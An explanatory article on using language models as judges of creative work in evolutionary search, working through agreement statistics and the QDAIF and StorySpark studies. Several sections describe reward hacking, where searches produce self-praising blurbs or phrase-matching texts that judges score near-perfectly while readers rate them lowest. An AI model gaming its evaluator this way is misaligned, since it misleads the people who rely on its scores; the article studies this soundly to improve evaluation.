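# Checking a language model's quality scores against human ratings in creative search

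## How a language model scores creative work and how its scores are compared with people's

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can assess writing as well as produce it. Researchers give it a poem, ask how good the poem is, and get back a number. They do this because a program can write far more poems than anyone has time to read, and human readers cost money. The practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). Some researchers use it only to compare finished systems. Others use the scores to guide a program that is still searching for better work. The scores matter more there because they determine which works the program keeps.

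*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of this kind, QDAIF, and applies it to poetry, with OpenAI's GPT-4 both writing and rating the poems. The program keeps a grid of 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick, hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic, reflective). In each round, it picks a poem from the grid at random and has GPT-4 write a new one inspired by it, in a different genre and tone. GPT-4 then names the genre and tone that best fit the new poem and rates its quality from 1 to 10. The program puts the new poem in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-rated poem, which the new one replaces. Only poems in the grid can inspire later ones, so GPT-4's ratings help determine which poems influence the rest of the search. The experiment ran for 200 rounds.

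More recent searches keep this outline but elaborate the steps. *StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) evolves story premises piece by piece: background, persona, event, ending and twist. Mutation rewrites a candidate in response to the model's criticism, and crossover combines two candidates. Each result gets marks from 0 to 100 for fascination, completeness and originality. During the search, the program favours candidates that no rival beats on one mark while at least matching on the other two. It does not average the marks, because a later piece may improve a premise that is original but still thin.

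A *judge* is a language model, or a vision-language model for images, that scores or compares creative works. *Judged fitness is* the judge's score when a search uses it to decide which works to keep. An *elite* is a work that the search keeps because it has the highest judged fitness, overall or within its category, such as the poem in the "dark sonnet" cell. *Typical outputs* are works sampled without selection by the judge, such as the poems GPT-4 writes when simply asked for poems. Studies usually measure agreement between judges and people on typical outputs, but a search returns elites, and it is not yet known whether the agreement holds for them.

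In the poetry experiment, Bradley and colleagues added up the ratings of the best poem in every cell, for a maximum of 250. QDAIF reached 130 on average, against 76 for 200 poems written independently. But GPT-4 gave all of these ratings, and the paper's human ratings cover stories and opinion pieces, not poems. QDAIF therefore filled more cells with poems that GPT-4 rates well, but the experiment didn't test whether readers would prefer them.

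### Three ways to get a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities can be used to score a text. For its stories and opinion pieces, QDAIF asks a judge model whether the text is a good one on the requested topic, and calculates the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar metric for images, VQAScore, which asks whether an image matches a text and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Such scales are uneven. When Bradley and colleagues used answer probabilities to place stories between romance and horror, equal steps in the number did not correspond to equal changes in the story, so they had to space their categories more closely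 towards the ends. It is therefore hard to say how much a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 means.

Asking for a rating is simpler. Bradley and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate poems out of ten. Many studies break the rating into parts. Chen and colleagues have a judge give posters and other designs five whole-number marks from 0 to 10, then take a weighted average in which creative originality counts for 30% and visual organization for 15%. The researchers chose those weights, and a different set could reorder the designs. Ratings are repeatable, though. When Bradley and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the same poem again, its rating changed by no more than one point.

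The remaining method is pairwise choice, in which the judge sees two works and picks the better one. The judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently from one work to the next, but the order in which the works appear can affect its choice. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, therefore ran every comparison in both orders and counted a tie if the winner changed. They compared chatbot answers, not creative writing. The five judges gave consistent verdicts across the two orders in 78.5 to 89.4 percent of cases. To turn the choices into a ranking, Han and Kim fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s* such that the chance of A beating B is *s*A / (*s*A + *s*B).

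Comparing works in pairs during a search requires many comparisons, since 200 poems make 19,900 pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore use scores out of 100 to guide the search and compare only finished premises in pairs. They use pairs for that step because, they argue, absolute scores for creative work are difficult to calibrate.

### Agreement between a judge and two readers, worked by hand

Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, and a judge each score six poems from 1 to 10. The figures are invented.

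| Poem | Ana | Ben | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of works to which two raters give identical scores. Ana and Ben match on poems 1, 5 and 6, so their agreement is 50 percent. Ana and the judge match on none, so their agreement is 0 percent.

Some matches would happen by luck, and *Cohen's kappa* subtracts them. Ana and Ben each used the scores 2 to 7 once. Had they handed these out blindly, the chance of both giving a particular poem a 2 would be 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, and likewise for each of the other five scores, so the expected agreement is 6/36, or 0.167. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected, divided by the most that the difference could be:

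κ = (0.500 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.40

The observed agreement between Ana and the judge is 0. The only scores they both used are 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the expected agreement is 4/36, or 0.111, and kappa is (0 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.111) = −0.125. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce, so on this evidence one would reject the judge.

*Spearman's rho* gives the opposite advice. It discards the scores and compares ranks. Ana ranks the poems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 from worst to best, and the judge ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5. The differences in rank are zero for four poems and one for the other two, and their squares sum to 2. With *n* works and no ties,

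ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94

The squared differences between Ana's and Ben's ranks sum to 6, so rho is 0.83, and by this measure the judge agrees with Ana more than Ben does. *Kendall's tau* counts pairs instead and gives a similar result. Six poems make 15 pairs. Ana and the judge put 14 of them in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. For Ana and Ben it is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73.

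The kappa and rank results are consistent because the judge puts the poems in nearly Ana's order but scores them two points too high on average. Kappa reflects only the gap in level, and the rank statistics reflect only the order. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calculates kappa as well as correlation because a judge can correlate perfectly with people while being consistently harsh or lenient.

Two further statistics take account of how far apart the scores are. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. If disagreement is measured by squared difference, it averages 1.0 between Ana's and Ben's scores for the same poem and 6.36 between any two of their twelve pooled scores, so alpha is 1 − 1.0/6.36 = 0.84. For Ana and the judge it is 1 − 4.33/8.55 = 0.49. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing scores, as *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues,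 2026) notes. Only the version for unordered categories counts every disagreement equally, whatever its size, although *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) describes alpha as an all-or-nothing measure.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the works rather than from the raters. Different versions of the ICC can give very different results. For Ana and the judge, it is 0.60 if a constant offset between their scores counts as disagreement and 0.94 if it doesn't.

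| Statistic | Ana and Ben | Ana and the judge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 50% | 0% | Luck; near misses |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | −0.13 | Near misses, unless weighted |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.84 | 0.49 | Whether level or order is at fault |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.85 | 0.60 | Whether level or order is at fault |
| ICC, consistency | 0.83 | 0.94 | A constant offset |
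| Spearman's rho | 0.83 | 0.94 | Level and spacing of scores |
| Kendall's tau | 0.73 | 0.87 | Level and spacing of scores |

A constant offset doesn't affect a search that only compares works with one another, since adding two points to every poem's score doesn't change which poems survive. Rank correlation ignores such an offset too, but a high value can hide errors among the best works. In the table, Ana and the judge disagree only on the order of poems 5 and 6, the best two. A search that used the judge's scores to keep a single poem would keep number 5, although both readers prefer number 6. The rho of 0.94 gives a mistake at the top no more weight than one at the bottom. The correlation within a narrow band of high scores may also be much lower than the overall one, an effect called range restriction.

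Published figures for agreement among human readers of poetry vary widely. In *Shaer* (2026), a study of Arabic poetry generation, three annotators using a written rubric reached an alpha of 0.90 for coherence and about 0.76 for meaning, fluency and poeticness. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five students of Korean literature ranked poems by how naturally they read as human work, and reached 0.378. Scoring with a rubric and ranking are such different tasks that these figures are weak evidence of which group of readers agrees more.

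Negative kappas also occur in real data. Three annotators in *CreativeInstruct* (2026) compared sets of five-sentence stories from two systems, and their kappa was 0.720 for overall creativity, 0.417 for diversity and −0.167 for quality. The paper suggests that the small number of annotations may be the cause, drops quality from the human comparison and relies on automatic metrics for it. This is an odd remedy, because if readers cannot agree on which stories are better, there are no consistent human judgments to check the automatic metrics against.

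A language model can score stories consistently and still agree poorly with people. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for a story judge, but these compare the judge with itself over three runs. Chhun and colleagues' best judge had an ICC of 0.93 with itself on story coherence, compared with 0.29 among human raters, yet its agreement with those raters on individual stories was weak.

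### Single works and whole systems

That weak agreement was a Kendall's tau of 0.25, averaged over six criteria such as empathy, surprise and complexity, on 1,056 short stories by people and by older story-writing programs. Averaging the scores of each program's stories first, and then comparing how the judge and people rank the programs, raises the same judge's tau to 0.70, compared with 0.73 for an individual human rater. Correlation over stories is called *item-level* agreement, and correlation over programs is called *system-level* agreement. The judges in that study were small models that newer ones have long since surpassed, but the gap between item-level and system-level agreement does not depend on the models' age.

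A judge can be poor at telling which of two stories is better and still be good at telling which of two programs writes better stories, because averaging reduces error. If its errors on individual stories are unrelated, the error in the mean of a hundred stories is a tenth of the error on one. Averaging does not cancel errors that all point the same way, however, so a judge can still rank programs badly. Han and Kim preregistered the prediction that their five judges would agree poorly with people on single verdicts but well on the ranking of nine chatbots, with a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa on single verdicts was indeed low, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, with a range from 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for two of the others. Three of the five judges failed to recover the human preference on a quarter or more of the pairs of chatbots, even with up to a hundred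 verdicts per pair.

A search chooses among individual works, often all by the same writing model, so the item-level figure is the relevant one. Even that figure may be too high for this purpose, because Chhun and colleagues pool the stories of all the programs before correlating. Some of the 0.25 could come from the judge recognizing that one program is better than another, which doesn't help it pick the best of a hundred stories by a single program.

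### How far readers' disagreement limits the result

Han and Kim's study uses a single user's vote as the human reference for each comparison. If that user had odd taste or voted carelessly, even a perfect judge would appear mistaken. Some of the low kappa is therefore due to the voters, and interpreting any measure of agreement with people requires knowing how well people agree with each other.

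Researchers commonly make that comparison in a faulty way, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. In the study, 162 people worked with language models on three tasks: reproducing a target image, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. GPT-5 scored the results. To check its scores, three members of the researchers' laboratory rated 54 submissions for each task on the same rubric. The Spearman correlations are below, with two calculated columns added.

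| Task | Raters with each other | Judge with the mean of three raters | Expected for a fourth rater with that mean | Expected for a perfect judge with that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Outreach message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Acronym building | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Morabito and colleagues average the columns, get 0.298 for the raters and 0.301 for the judge, and conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They also describe human agreement as the practical ceiling for any automated scorer. But on images the judge gets 0.575, well above the human figure of 0.387, which suggests that the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

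They do not. Think of each reader's score as the quality that readers perceive in common plus something peculiar to that reader. When two readers are correlated, both sets of peculiarities drag the correlation down. When a judge is correlated with the mean of three readers, the peculiarities on the human side have partly cancelled, and the judge faces an easier target. The size of the advantage is a matter of arithmetic. If readers correlate at *r* with each other and a judge correlates at *j* with a single reader, its correlation with the mean of *k* readers is

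*j* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

With three readers, the multiplier is 1.30 for images (*r* = 0.387) and 1.44 for acronyms (*r* = 0.226). A fourth person from the same pool, whose ratings correlated with each of the others' at the usual rate, would be expected to reach 0.50 on images and 0.32 on acronyms. (The formula assumes equally reliable raters and Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves, so it is an approximation for Spearman's rho.) The judge does slightly better than this fourth person on images and about half as well on the other tasks. The sample is small, however, and the 95 percent interval for acronyms runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.41. That range includes both 0.32 and zero, so it is quite possible that the judge is as good as a fourth rater on acronyms, and also possible that its scores are unrelated to how funny people find them.

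Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the effect directly, using answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On the one criterion whose answer raters could verify, judges correlated at 0.418 with single raters and at 0.519 with the mean of three, as the formula predicts. The raters correlated at 0.474 with each other, so the judges fall below people on the first figure and above them on the second. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by holding out one rater and comparing both that person and the judge with the mean of the other two. The mismatched comparison is still common. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge's correlation with the mean of 16 experts to the correlation between individual experts, and averaging 16 raters raises the judge's correlation even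 more than averaging three.

Other designs are also fair. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) correlates each of 36 participants' ratings with the mean of the others' and finds that GPT-5 does better than 29 of them. It also reports a "rater equivalence" of about two, meaning that GPT-5 agrees with the group about as well as the average of two randomly chosen people does. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the same leave-one-out method to calculate a ceiling for a typical rater, and calculates a stricter ceiling from the reliability of the averaged ratings. In classical test theory, a perfect judge's correlation with the mean is the square root of that reliability, and the last column of the table uses this formula.

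*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a rule for deciding whether to accept a judge. It holds out each human annotator in turn and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the remaining annotators. The judge passes if, with some allowance for its lower cost, it wins at least half of these comparisons. The test requires every annotator to have rated every item. Omar and colleagues remove this requirement. They draw a panel of at least three human ratings for each item, replace one at random with the judge's rating, and check whether agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, falls. By default, the judge passes if disagreement grows by no more than about a tenth. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed, rising to 95 when each judge had its best prompt. They advise against running the test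 where human agreement is below 0.2, because there is hardly any shared opinion for the judge to match.

None of this is possible with a single rater. The poetry judge's scores in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) correlate at 0.74 with one person's blind scores for 30 poems. That is high, but it measures agreement with only that person, as the paper acknowledges. A second reader might have given quite different scores.

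Disagreement between readers can reflect differences in taste rather than noise. Two people who disagree about a joke may each be consistent, and the average of their ratings matches neither person's taste. Omar and colleagues concede that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and propose running the test separately for each group. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends splitting the items by how uncertain the human labels are, because one overall correlation can hide a judge's errors on the clear cases.

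### Independent ratings and blind comparison

Creative work has no answer key, so researchers need a reason to treat human ratings as a standard. The usual reason comes from the *consensual assessment technique*, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, the technique relies on independent judgments by evaluators who are familiar with the relevant domain. If the raters confer, their agreement may reflect the opinion of whoever spoke first. If they don't know the field, they may agree on something superficial, such as rhyme. When people who know the field work separately and still favor the same works, their agreement is evidence that the ratings measure something.

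Few studies of judges meet all of the technique's requirements. The Korean poetry study, whose raters were five literature students, comes close. The *CreativeInstruct* annotators were students with backgrounds in language technology, and the raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* came from computer science, mathematics and business. The raters' lack of expertise may not matter for acronyms, since it is unclear who would be an expert on funny ones, but it might matter for poems and stories, where experts and ordinary readers do not always want the same things.

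A *blind comparison* is a rating task in which people do not know which method, model or person made each work, or what score it received. Morabito and colleagues hid the model's identity, the experimental condition and GPT-5's scores. The Arabic and Korean studies also shuffled the poems so that no system always came first. Judges need to be blinded too. Chen and colleagues had their judge score award-winning designs alongside generated ones, and withheld the award status, model names and filenames from it.

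Raters can have a stake in the results even when the texts are unlabeled. The readers in the QDAIF study rated texts blind, but they were co-authors and selected colleagues, and Morabito's raters knew the project's general aims. Someone who knows what the researchers hope to find, and has seen many of the system's outputs, may recognize its style without a label.

Readers also shouldn't know whether the judge selected a work, which is only possible if they see both selected and unselected works. In *Shaer*, the average marks of three judges determined which poems from each system went to the annotators. This is a reasonable way to compare systems at their best, but it can't show whether the judges chose well, because the annotators never saw the poems the judges passed over. To test that, a study has to mix elites with typical outputs of the same writing model and have people score them all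 blind.

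## Stories evolved under a language model's quality score

GPT-4's poems are a small part of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (ICLR 2024). In most of the paper, Bradley and colleagues use smaller models to evolve short stories and opinion pieces, and they asked people to rate the elites from those searches. It is the founding study of this kind of search but not the state of the art. By 2026, newer methods were using it as a baseline, and *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports a 41 percent higher score for filling a grid with good creative writing. The older paper is still worth studying because it prints the texts that people rated beside the judge's scores and the readers', so anyone can see where they disagree.

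### Filling a grid of stories

QDAIF is built on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. MAP-Elites divides the space of possible works into cells and searches for the best work in each. Researchers had used it to evolve designs for walking robots, for example, with cells for different heights, widths and masses. A program can measure those properties directly, but not whether a story is a romance or how good it is, so QDAIF uses a language model to judge both.

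The stories had to contain a suspicious spy and a rich politician. Some runs sorted them by genre, from horror to romance, and others by ending, from tragic to happy. The opinion pieces concerned eating vegetables and plant-based foods, and the grid sorted them from negative to positive. In each case the grid was a single row of 20 cells. A standard run started from three hand-written examples and lasted 2,000 rounds, each with four steps:

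1. The program draws three texts from the grid at random and lists them in a prompt as examples.
2. A writing model with 13 billion parameters continues the list with a new text. This is the mutation: the new text tends to resemble its three parents.
3. A judge, a 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to follow instructions, answers two questions about the new text. Its "yes" or "no" on quality gives the judged fitness, from 0 to 1. Its choice between, say, "horror" and "romance" gives the cell.
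4. If the cell is empty, the new text goes in. If it isn't, the text with the higher fitness takes the cell.

A new story with a fitness of 0.98 that belongs in cell 14 replaces an occupant with 0.97 but not one with 0.99, regardless of the stories in the other 19 cells. A low-scoring story can therefore survive if it is the highest-scoring of its kind. In one finished run, the story at the horror end had a fitness of 0.818, while the other four that readers saw from that run had 0.986 or more. A search for quality alone would probably have dropped the horror story, and no later horror story could have descended from it. Under this replacement rule, the fitness in a cell can never fall, whether or not the stories get better.

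Bradley and colleagues compared QDAIF with four simpler methods. Fixed prompting generates 2,000 texts, without any search, from one prompt containing the three hand-written examples. A second method does the same but shuffles the order of the examples. Random search feeds new texts back into the prompt regardless of their fitness. Quality-only search keeps the 100 texts with the highest fitness and ignores genre, ending and sentiment. The judge scored all the texts, and each method's *QD score* was the sum of the highest fitness in every cell. QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four methods in every domain.

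### Two readers for each text

The human study covered 28 experiments. Twelve used versions of QDAIF, twelve used the simpler methods, and four used a different kind of fitness score, based on text embeddings. Bradley and colleagues took five texts from each experiment, from cells spread along the row, for 140 in total. The six annotators were all co-authors or colleagues. Two of them read each text independently, for a total of 280 annotations. They rated each text's quality blind from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and relevance to the topic, and gave it one of three labels, such as horror, romance or neutral.

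The two readers of a text differed by 0.9 points on average. They were two points apart in 15 percent of cases and three points apart in 5 percent. Two people who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would differ by 1.6 points on average. The readers therefore shared some idea of quality, but the average of two ratings is a rough measure of any single text.

The readers saw only elites. Even for fixed prompting, which involves no search, they read the text with the highest judged fitness in its cell out of 2,000 attempts. The study therefore compares elites from different methods and, like *Shaer*, cannot show whether the judge chose well, because the readers saw no typical outputs.

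### Agreement on labels is not agreement on quality

The abstract of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF) claims reasonable agreement between AI and human evaluation, and the main results give a human–AI agreement of 0.833 for QDAIF. This figure is the share of cases in which the AI judge and a human reader put a text in the same category, so it doesn't depend on how good the readers thought the texts were. It is also based on few cases. Each of QDAIF's 15 texts had two readers, and 25 of the 30 resulting labels matched the judge's. Fixed prompting scored 0.800, with 24 matching labels.

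Over the whole study, the judge matched a reader's label 73 percent of the time, as often as two readers matched each other. With three labels, chance alone would produce a match in about a third of cases. But agreement on labels and story quality don't necessarily rise together. In a side experiment, Bradley and colleagues gave the judge worked examples of horror and romance before asking it for a story's genre. With eight examples, readers' average quality rating for the resulting stories rose from 3.43 to 4.03, while agreement on genre fell from 80 percent to 57 percent.

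The quality ratings are less favorable to the search. Each domain figure below is the mean of ten ratings of five texts, and each overall figure is the mean of 30 ratings of 15 texts.

| Method | Opinions | Stories by genre | Stories by ending | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompting, no search | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.133 |
| Same examples, shuffled | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.500 |
| Random search | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.300 |
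| Search on quality alone | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.533 |
| QDAIF | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.900 |
| QDAIF, no hand-written examples | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.233 |

Readers liked the texts from fixed prompting best. Bradley and colleagues reply that QDAIF is meant to produce variety as well as quality. They calculate a human version of the QD score, which adds up the average rating in each category that readers recognized. QDAIF gets 0.772 out of a maximum of 1 and fixed prompting gets 0.767, effectively a tie, although the language model's scores showed a significant lead for QDAIF.

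The gap between 4.133 and 3.900 probably means little. The methods in the first two rows of the table use the same three examples and differ only in whether their order changes, yet one is rated 0.9 points higher on genre and the other 1.4 points higher on endings. Language models are sensitive to the order of examples, as Bradley and colleagues suggest, but five texts from a single run could easily produce swings of this size by chance. The difference of 0.23 is well within that noise, as is QDAIF's lead of 0.37 over search on quality alone. The human ratings therefore don't establish whether the search made the texts better or worse.

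Fixed prompting owes its lead entirely to the opinion pieces, where it scored a perfect 5.0 against QDAIF's 3.2. QDAIF was ahead on both story tasks. The difference may come from the judge's prompts. For stories, the prompt asked for good flow and an interesting plot, and warned against repeated sentences, titles and web addresses. For opinion pieces, it asked only whether the text was about liking or disliking vegetables and explained why, which a repetitive text can satisfy. One QDAIF elite with a fitness of 0.998 states three times that its author would rather have scrambled eggs for breakfast than vegetables, and readers gave it 2.5. With so few texts the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits what one would expect if the search produced more of what the prompt rewarded, since the opinion prompt did not ask for good writing.

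The judge's scores and the readers' ratings also differed on which writing model was best. When Bradley and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter writer of the genre stories with larger models, readers' ratings rose from 3.43 to 3.60 with 30 billion parameters and 4.03 with 70 billion. But the largest model had the lowest QD score of the three.

### Starting without examples

The largest difference in the human study is between QDAIF runs that started from the three hand-written examples and runs that started from texts the writing model produced from a bare instruction. Readers gave the seeded runs a mean score of 3.900 and the unseeded runs 2.233. Each mean again comes from 15 texts, but the gap is seven times as large as the one between QDAIF and fixed prompting, and the seeded runs scored higher in all three domains.

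The language model judge's QD scores were perhaps a little higher for runs seeded with hand-written examples, but the difference was within the margin of error. Anyone who had only these scores would have concluded that the examples were optional.

The problem is visible in the unseeded genre run, where four of the five texts are short blurbs praising a story that doesn't exist. One, with a fitness of 0.995, announces a tale about a spook and a wealthy politician and adds, "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense." The four blurbs have fitnesses from 0.977 to 0.998, but both readers gave every one of them a 1, the lowest possible rating. The fifth text narrates a scene in which a politician stands in a doorway with a knife. Readers gave it a 3, while the judge gave it the lowest fitness of the five, 0.881. The judge had been asked whether the text contained a high-quality story,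 and the blurbs state that it does.

Self-praise doesn't always put readers off, though. An elite from the seeded run also opens with a description of itself as suspenseful and exciting, but then tells how a spy named Nora discovers a letter from the politician she loves. The judge scored it 0.991 and the readers gave it 4.5. The seeds seem to have kept the search among texts that are recognizably stories, where a high fitness is still some indication of quality.

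Using a smaller mutation also helped. In a variant called LMX-Replace, each new text comes from a prompt in which only one of the parent's three examples has changed. Readers gave the unseeded version of this variant 2.800 overall. In the opinion task they gave it 4.3, compared with 3.7 for the seeded version. So an unseeded search doesn't always go wrong, but the researchers couldn't tell from the judge's scores when it had.

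### Above 0.995

Bradley and colleagues grouped all the rated texts into bands by the language model's fitness score and compared the average human rating in each band. Texts with low fitness were mostly bad, and human ratings rose with fitness over most of the range. This relationship disappeared in the top band, from 0.995 to 1. They conclude that very high scores can fail to distinguish good texts from bad ones, and that people may even prefer texts with slightly lower scores.

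The opinion pieces support this, and those with the highest fitness even had a lower average human rating than the rest. The paper prints 40 of them with their scores, not counting the embedding runs. The ten with a fitness of 0.995 or more have an average human rating of 2.5, compared with 4.0 for the other 30. But nine of the ten come from two runs, so this is closer to two pieces of evidence than to ten. One of those runs was unseeded, and its texts keep breaking off to repeat the instruction from the prompt.

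The judge's preference is the weakest guide to a reader's when both texts already score very high. This matters more for a search than for an ordinary test of a judge, because by the later rounds a search is mostly replacing one very high score with another. Bradley and colleagues set the minimum standard for a later experiment at a fitness of 0.8, because readers' ratings were already generally high at that level, and the judge is useful for reaching it. But all 20 opinion pieces that readers saw from QDAIF had a fitness above 0.97. Ten of them differed from one another by less than a hundredth of a point, while their human ratings ran from 1 to 4.

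Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, though range restriction is among the other possible explanations. As remedies they propose seeding, training judges to recognize texts that exploit them, and using several judges with different blind spots. The human study includes only seeding. The judge was also weak by today's standards. After training, it scored 58 percent on a three-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another. A better model would presumably not give a blurb a high score, but this experiment can't show whether its scores would also be unreliable in a top band, one that is higher and harder to spot.

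### Matching a phrase instead of answering a question

Before language models could answer questions reliably, a common way to score a text automatically was to compare it with a reference. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two texts, their *cosine similarity* is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

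which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For four runs on the opinion task, Bradley and colleagues used as fitness the similarity between each text and the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

The search found texts that resembled the phrase. "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods" had a similarity of 0.923 in one run and 0.929 in another. Of the 20 texts that readers saw, seven had a similarity above 0.9, and both readers rated all seven 1. The other 13 had an average rating of 2.3. The highest-rated text, which received a 4, had a similarity of only 0.738. It says that eating more vegetables and plant-based foods is fantastic.

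Readers gave the four embedding runs average ratings of 1.3, 1.7, 2.1 and 2.3. The matching runs with the language-model judge got 1.7, 3.2, 4.3 and 3.7. Each average comes from five texts, but the judge runs scored higher in all four comparisons, even though the judge was also asked only about relevance in this task. Asking a model whether a text is on topic is evidently harder to exploit than measuring how close the text is to a description of the topic.

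An early version of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, which the AI company Aleph Alpha published on its blog in May 2023, already had this problem. The search generated reviews of the film *Die Hard* and scored their fitness by similarity to the words "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". By round 500, one of the most positive reviews in the grid read, in full, "This is review for the movie Die Hard." The researchers called this reward hacking. In a larger version of the same experiment, with 400 cells, the search scored 136 against 42 for fixed prompting, but a reader could not have told from those totals that some of the texts weren't real reviews.

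### Poems that only GPT-4 rated

GPT-4, which rated the paper's poems, was a stronger judge than the model that rated the stories. But without human ratings of the poems, we can't tell whether its scores also diverge from human ratings at the top of the scale.

The printed examples give some reason to doubt GPT-4's judgments. A limerick has one verse of five lines. GPT-4 gave 7 out of 10 to a reflective limerick of that form and 9 out of 10 to one with five verses. It also classed a three-line poem as a romantic sonnet. Bradley and colleagues remark that the more highly rated poems tend to be longer and closer to the conventions of their genre. The limericks are a counterexample to the claim about conventions, and the higher ratings for longer poems could reflect either better poems or just a bias toward length.

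It is also unclear how much the search contributed. The requests for the 200 independent poems didn't specify genre or tone, so the poems left many cells empty. When Bradley and colleagues named a random genre and tone in each request, plain prompting matched a version of QDAIF that had the same guidance. With an older version of GPT-4, the search still did better.

### StorySpark and its four readers

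Three years later, Yang and colleagues had much stronger models to work with. For each genre, their search for story premises, StorySpark, keeps six backgrounds, then four personas per background, three events per persona, two endings per event and two twists per ending. That makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 288 finished premises per genre, and 4,032 over 14 genres.

At every stage, StorySpark generates more candidates than it keeps, such as 18 backgrounds for six places and 12 personas for every four it keeps. Since a persona can't be judged by itself, the model combines the parts chosen so far into a single sentence, which the judge scores. Across all stages, the judge scores about 1,600 fragments per genre. StorySpark gives the writing model the judge's criticisms as well as high-scoring examples, whereas QDAIF gave it only the examples. The criticisms should make it easier for the model to write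 to the judge's preferences, which could make the stories better or worse.

The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the premises, scores them during the search and produces the main final scores. It gave StorySpark an overall score of 86.20 out of 100, based on 1,000 premises per method. The closest competitor was a plain prompt with a few example premises, which Yang and colleagues call CPX. It scored 84.99. Nearly all of StorySpark's lead came from originality, where it scored 83.37 and CPX scored 78.96. The two were level on fascination, and CPX was slightly ahead on completeness.

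Because a model's scores for its own search are weak evidence, Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which took no part in the search, score the same premises. It put StorySpark ahead of the strongest rival by almost the same margin, 1.24 points. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5.2 still favored StorySpark over each rival directly, but its overall ranking from those comparisons put CPX first. Pairwise judgments were unreliable here, however. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two premises, DeepSeek's verdicts conflicted in 2,331 of 5,600 cases, or 42 percent, and they counted those as ties. They had deliberately paired premises of similar standing, which made the choices hard. GPT-5.2's results show that the effect isn't entirely peculiar to DeepSeek, but it could still come from a bias that language models share.

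Four students from the researchers' peer network, unpaid and not involved in the project, rated 20 premises from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. They didn't know which source each premise came from, and each student read the premises in a different random order. The sources were StorySpark; MoPS, an earlier program that assembles premises from a fixed stock of parts; Storium, a collaborative storytelling site; and WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit.

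| Source | Fascination: readers | Fascination: judge | Originality: readers | Originality: judge | Overall: readers | Overall: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StorySpark | 2.70 | 87.78 | 3.12 | 83.37 | 3.30 | 86.20 |
| MoPS | 2.90 | 87.09 | 2.66 | 77.78 | 3.20 | 84.23 |
| WritingPrompts | 2.81 | 82.26 | 2.29 | 56.40 | 2.38 | 66.58 |
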